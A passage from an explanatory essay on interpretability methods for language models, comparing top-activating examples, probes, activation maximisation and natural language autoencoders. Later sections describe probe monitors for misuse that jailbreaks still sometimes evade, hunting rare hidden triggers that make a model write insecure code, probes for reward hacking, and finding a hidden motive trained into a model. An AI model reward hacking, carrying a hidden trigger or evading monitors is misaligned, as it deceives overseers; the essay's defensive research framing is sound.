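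A test that doesn't use a label can show whether a low score is due to the unit. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, a scorer tries to pick out the one text in a set that doesn't activate a latent. Across 56 latents, the rank correlation between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores and human scores was 0.85, so a language model can do most of this scoring. The latents usually scored as somewhat more interpretable with human scorers. If a latent does well on this test but its label does badly on detection, the label probably needs rewriting. If both scores are low, there may be no clear pattern to describe.

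Paulo and Belrose also tried a version that needs less computation, in which a small model turns each text into a vector and the score depends on whether activating texts have similar vectors. Its results were close to chance except for the strongest activations, probably because the vectors reflect the whole text and not just the token on which the latent fires. Its scores correlated with human results at only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for language models doing the intruder test.

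A small experiment from May 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret a low score. A researcher labelled 40 latents from Gemma 3 27B using two methods. One used the top five examples, and the other used descriptions of the model's activations on the top examples, written by a network trained to put activations into words. Labels from both methods scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing.

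The researcher suspected that labels based on so few examples didn't fit the other examples. For one latent, the top three texts were about selling goods on the website Redbubble, but the seventh was a software release note and the eighth was about an Indian bandit. Such a mismatch would explain the poor labels from top examples, and the latent may have had no single theme. But the experiment had no control that could rule out a faulty test.

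The simplest way to check a scorer is to test it on some labels known to be right and some that belong to other units, as Kopf and colleagues did. If the correct labels score well and the mismatched ones score near chance, the scorer works, and a low score for a new label is evidence against that label. Without this check, it is risky to discard labels or units because of low scores.

### Causal tests

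All the scores above concern what activates a unit, not whether the model uses it.

Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the labelled neurons in tasks such as converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. For capitals, they ran the model on a prompt such as "The capital of Canada is" and replaced some neurons' activations with those from the same prompt about another place. If those neurons represent the location, the model should name the other place's capital.

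The neurons were chosen in three ways: by their GPT-4 labels, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words. On most tasks, editing neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as editing random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen by their activations.

Poor labels only partly explain these failures. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer, and even the best selection needed hundreds of neurons. Even a perfectly accurate label for one neuron might therefore fail this test, because the model spreads the information across many neurons.

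Recent work on SAE latents scores causal effects separately. *SharedSAE* (2026), which uses one set of latents for several language models, first discards labels that don't identify their latent clearly enough. It then scores the remaining labels on purity (whether the label distinguishes the latent's activations from unrelated ones) and faithfulness (whether changing the latent affects the behaviour the label describes).

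## Choosing and combining the methods

The choice of method depends on whether a researcher starts from a unit or a concept, and on how many units need labels.

| | Top-activating examples | Probe | Activation maximisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question it answers | Which real inputs make this unit fire most? | Can a classifier read this concept from the activations? | What is the strongest input that a search can find for this unit? |
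| What it needs | A large corpus similar to the model's training data | Labelled examples with closely matched negatives | The model's weights, but no data |
| Cost | One corpus pass for all units, then less than a cent per label | Hours of labelling, then almost nothing to run | About 80 seconds of GPU time per latent |
| Typical error | The label fits only one corpus or only the strongest activations | The probe detects something that accompanies the concept | The search fails, and its string has an accidental theme |
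| Check that exposes the error | A second corpus, weaker examples, and similar texts on which the unit is silent | Test data from another source, and the highest-scoring texts in ordinary traffic | The corpus maximum, and ordinary sentences with the same theme |

### What each method costs

A researcher needs to run a corpus through the model only once to get examples for every unit. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion weights, a corpus of 10 million tokens requires about 5 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, at roughly two per weight for each token. That takes about 17 minutes at 50 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for one GPU. At the prices that Paulo and colleagues gave in 2024, writing labels for all the latents of a 16,384-latent autoencoder for this model would cost about $3, and testing all the labels on 100 texts each would cost about $97.

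Optimisation needs a separate run for every unit. Cardoso and colleagues report that a single run took about 80 seconds on an NVIDIA A40 GPU. At that rate, 16,384 latents would take about 15 days, and 131,072 latents would take four months. By these rough figures, the corpus pass uses as much GPU time as optimising text for 13 latents.

Optimisation can take less compute than a corpus search when a researcher is studying only one or two units. Cardoso and colleagues point out that corpus searches take a great deal of compute when the target is a direction found by another technique, or a group of latents, because the whole search is then run for that target alone. One way to avoid this is to save the activation vectors during the first pass. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 10 million vectors take up about 46 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The researcher can then find the top examples for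 any new direction in that layer without running the model again.

Most of the time needed to build a probe goes into labelling examples by hand. Labelling 1,000 texts at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours, while running the model on them takes seconds.

### Surveying thousands of unknown units

A survey should start with top-activating examples, because a probe needs a concept to start from and activation maximisation is too slow. Someone may already have done the work, which is worth checking first. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced 8.6 million neurons for nine models in November, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community, which still need testing.

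The survey can then use optimisation for the latents that need it, such as those whose examples fit two different labels or whose highest activation in the corpus is suspiciously low. If 200 of the 16,384 latents fall into these groups, one run for each takes about four and a half hours in total.

A newer option is to let AI agents run the experiments. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire did this for the MLP neurons of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Given only an agent's description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison passages were random, so this figure doesn't rule out overly broad descriptions. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is better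 evidence for them.

Tigges and colleagues also give a reason to worry less about weak activations, at least for neurons in this model. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, and most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. In the ResNet channels that Oikarinen and Weng studied, by contrast, the top tenth of images accounted for less than a third of the effect. Even so, 3% of a corpus of 10 million tokens is 300,000 tokens, far more than the 20 or so that a labeller usually sees. Sampling from the whole 3% would be a sensible compromise.

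I suggest checking 100 randomly chosen labels by hand to decide when to stop. This takes about an hour and a half at the speed of the experts in the study by Kim and colleagues.

If 60 of 100 randomly sampled labels are good, the share of good labels in the whole survey is probably between 50 and 70%. The survey can end when that share is high enough for its purpose. A label that fails its test should get one rewrite. If the rewrite also fails, it is better to record "no clear pattern" than to guess a third time.

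### Detecting one known property at run time

Detecting misuse starts from a concept known in advance, so a probe is used first. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that both use probes as a first screen and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes read all layers and judge a request together with its answer, looking for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer and only the input, looking for cyberattacks. Known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried.

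Using two stages makes the warnings much more accurate in the earlier example of 10,000 messages, where the probe flagged nine real requests for help with a crime and 100 harmless messages. Suppose a language model then checks these 109 messages, confirming 95% of the real requests and wrongly confirming 2% of the harmless messages. About 8.6 real requests and two harmless messages remain, so 81% of the final warnings are right, compared with 8% for the probe alone. The language model reads only about 1% of the traffic. This calculation optimistically assumes that the language model is no more likely to misclassify the messages that the probe misclassified than any others.

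Top-activating examples are a good check on a probe. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by exploiting flaws in the grading. The signal may also occur without reward hacking. To check, a researcher can run the probe on ordinary traffic and read the highest-scoring texts. If many are harmless and have something in common, the researcher should add them to the training set as negatives. Low selectivity matters less for detecting a behaviour than for research, because a probe that has learned part of the task by itself is still useful if it works on new cases.

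The work can stop when the probe meets its target on fresh traffic and its highest-scoring texts show no new kind of mistake. Strict targets need large tests. If a probe catches all n new positive examples, its miss rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 positives with no misses. The test needs repeating when the traffic or the model changes.

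### Hunting for rare triggers of one suspicious unit

If amplifying a latent makes a model write insecure code, but the latent's top examples are weak and have no common theme, its real trigger may be too rare to appear in the corpus. If the trigger occurs once in 100 million tokens on average, a corpus of 10 million tokens has a 90% chance of not containing it. A corpus needs about 300 million tokens to have a 95% chance of containing it, and processing that many takes eight and a half hours at the rate estimated above. Twenty optimisation runs take less than half an hour, so activation maximisation should come first.

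The runs should vary in starting text and length. Once several strongly activating strings suggest a trigger, the corpus becomes useful again. A keyword search for the trigger is fast even in billions of tokens, and the model only has to run on the matches.

If ordinary texts with the trigger reliably activate the latent and close variants without it don't, the search can stop. It is harder to know when to stop a search that has found nothing. If each run has a 10% chance of finding the trigger, 20 runs will all miss it 12% of the time, and 44 runs, which take about an hour, will all miss it 1% of the time. The true chance isn't known for an unknown trigger, but a researcher can roughly estimate it by running the same search on latents with known, rare triggers. The search may be unable to find some triggers. For example, if a latent fires only on an exact phrase of eight tokens, and no part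 of the phrase has any effect, partial matches can't guide the search. The conclusion is then "no trigger found in 44 runs", reported with the size of the corpus.

### One latent through all three methods

In this invented example, a researcher scans 10 million tokens of web pages for a latent. Its highest activation is 14, and the top texts are about recalls of cars, pushchairs and baby food. The label "product recalls" has a recall of 85% and a precision of 80% on new web pages, so it looks good.

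The researcher then runs an optimisation ten times. Four strings exceed 14, and the strongest, "urgent recall batch retracted paper withdrawn", reaches 19. Papers and retractions have nothing to do with products, so the researcher tries some ordinary sentences:

| Text | Activation |
| --- | --- |
| The company has recalled 4,000 pushchairs | 13 |
| The journal has retracted the study because of faulty data | 12 |
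| The journal has published the study | 0 |
| The study contained faulty data | 0 |

The optimised text has revealed a trigger missing from the corpus, so the label becomes "withdrawing something already released because of a fault". If the retraction sentence had scored 0, the word "retracted" would have mattered only in an unnatural combination with other words, and the original label could have stayed. If all ten strings had peaked at 5, the search would have failed, and its strings would not have been evidence against the label.

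Next, the researcher trains a probe for the broader label. The positives are 500 texts about withdrawals, and the negatives are 500 texts about faulty products and studies that nobody withdrew. On texts from a new source, the probe is right 95% of the time. The latent alone, with the best cut-off, is right only 78% of the time, because it misses texts in which a newspaper takes back a story or a politician takes back a remark. Another latent fires on those texts, and a probe that uses just the two latents is right 93% of the time.

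So the layer contains the concept in a direction that no single unit matches. The probe is better for detecting withdrawals, and the original latent should get a narrower label, "withdrawing a faulty product or study".

The probe could also have given other conflicting results. If it had scored only 60% on product recalls, which the latent detects well, the problem would have to be in its training, since a linear probe could match the latent by using the same weights. It might have had too few training examples or used activations from the wrong token. If instead the probe had scored 95%, but the texts it scored highest in ordinary traffic were all official announcements, it would probably have learned the style of those announcements. The latent's label would then not need to change.

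### How much agreement is worth

Researchers have also used agreement to judge the methods themselves. In 2023, Fan and colleagues compared six ways of ranking neurons by how closely they match a concept, such as a part of speech. There is no list of correct neurons to check the rankings against, so researchers had usually trained a classifier on each method's top neurons, which favours methods based on classifiers. Fan and colleagues instead used a voting scheme that gave a method a high score if the others chose the same neurons.

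Three of the methods rank neurons by their weights in a linear classifier, each with a different penalty on large weights. A fourth fits a bell-shaped distribution to the activations and adds one neuron at a time. The other two need no classifier. One uses intersection over union (IoU), and the other, Probeless, takes the difference between a neuron's average activation on words that fit the concept and its average activation on words that don't.

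For parts of speech in BERT, the average overlap with the other methods was 0.27 for Probeless, 0.18 for one of the linear classifiers (ridge) and 0.02 for randomly chosen neurons. Two lists of 50 neurons with an overlap of 0.27 share about 21 neurons. The classifier test had instead ranked ridge above Probeless, with 95% accuracy against 92% when each supplied 30 neurons. The best methods shared more than 60% of their top neurons.

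This vote has a weakness, since three of the six methods are closely related. All six also use the same labelled words, so if those words share a quirk, the methods may all select neurons that detect it. Agreement between top-activating examples, a probe and optimised text is stronger evidence, because each relies on different inputs.

### Methods that write labels directly from activations

Some newer methods skip the examples and train a language model to describe activations. SAEVerbalizer, published by Meng and colleagues in August 2026, does this for SAE latents. It adds a latent's direction to a language model's activations as the model reads a fixed prompt, and the model's later layers learn to produce the latent's Neuronpedia label. After training on 12,000 to 48,000 latents, it can label other latents without running a corpus through the model.

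Meng and colleagues had a judge model compare the new labels with Neuronpedia's. For layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, with the largest training set, the labels agreed for 52 to 81% of latents, depending on the test set. Agreement was much lower in later layers and smaller models, falling to 4 to 11% for layer 22 of the 1B version. The test sets contained only latents whose Neuronpedia labels had passed a quality filter, so the results for all latents might be worse. Meng and colleagues note that agreement doesn't prove a label correct. Neuronpedia's labels come from top-activating examples, so a model trained to imitate them may also reproduce their faults.

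*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which need no existing labels for units. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of h. The reconstructor reads only this description and computes a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average ‖h − ĥ‖², so the verbaliser receives a higher reward when its description helps the reconstructor recover h.

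Before this training, both copies practise on Claude's summaries of the text that led to each activation. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The finished NLAs recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

An NLA describes the model's whole state at one token, whereas a label describes one unit across all inputs. Its descriptions are therefore most useful for suggesting what to look for. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the message. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left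 the answer in the original language.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than details, and that statements recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

There is some evidence that a verbaliser can also describe directions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues gave NLAs combinations of activations such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions included the expected word 80 to 87% of the time and almost never included the subtracted word. These are simple word analogies, so it is unclear how well this would work on an arbitrary SAE latent. Each NLA also works on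 only one layer, though the researchers could reuse one on lightly retrained versions of its model.

NLAs require too much computation for some jobs. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to read every token of a long transcript. At 300 tokens per activation, describing a 10,000-token transcript means generating 3 million tokens. Reading only a sample of tokens risks missing information. In one safety test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to 50 tokens from each response of several thousand tokens. The NLA detected the model's suspicion that it was being tested less often than the model openly stated that suspicion.

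### Does a good reconstruction make a description true?

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They consider intervention a better test. For example, when researchers replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with one of California, the capital the model named changed from Austin to Sacramento.

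A summer 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-7B supports their argument. An NLA that started out writing implausible statements learned to reconstruct activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible at the end of training. Even in NLAs that started with plausible statements, the plausible share fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Larger models may behave differently, but reconstruction accuracy can't serve as a measure of truth.

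Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened on Claude's activations when it was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the NLA's description to a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the activations. This changed the rhyme about half of the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results connect the state to the model's choice, but they say that what the state is remains an open question. A state that an NLA describes as "this is a test" might only reflect that the prompt looks artificial. Probes have the same problem, because they can detect a property that accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself.

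NLAs have nevertheless been useful. In one exercise, an AI agent without access to the training data had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. According to Anthropic, it succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools. The agent could test each idea by questioning the model, so a false description slowed the agent down but did not necessarily lead it to a wrong answer.

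Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. However, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
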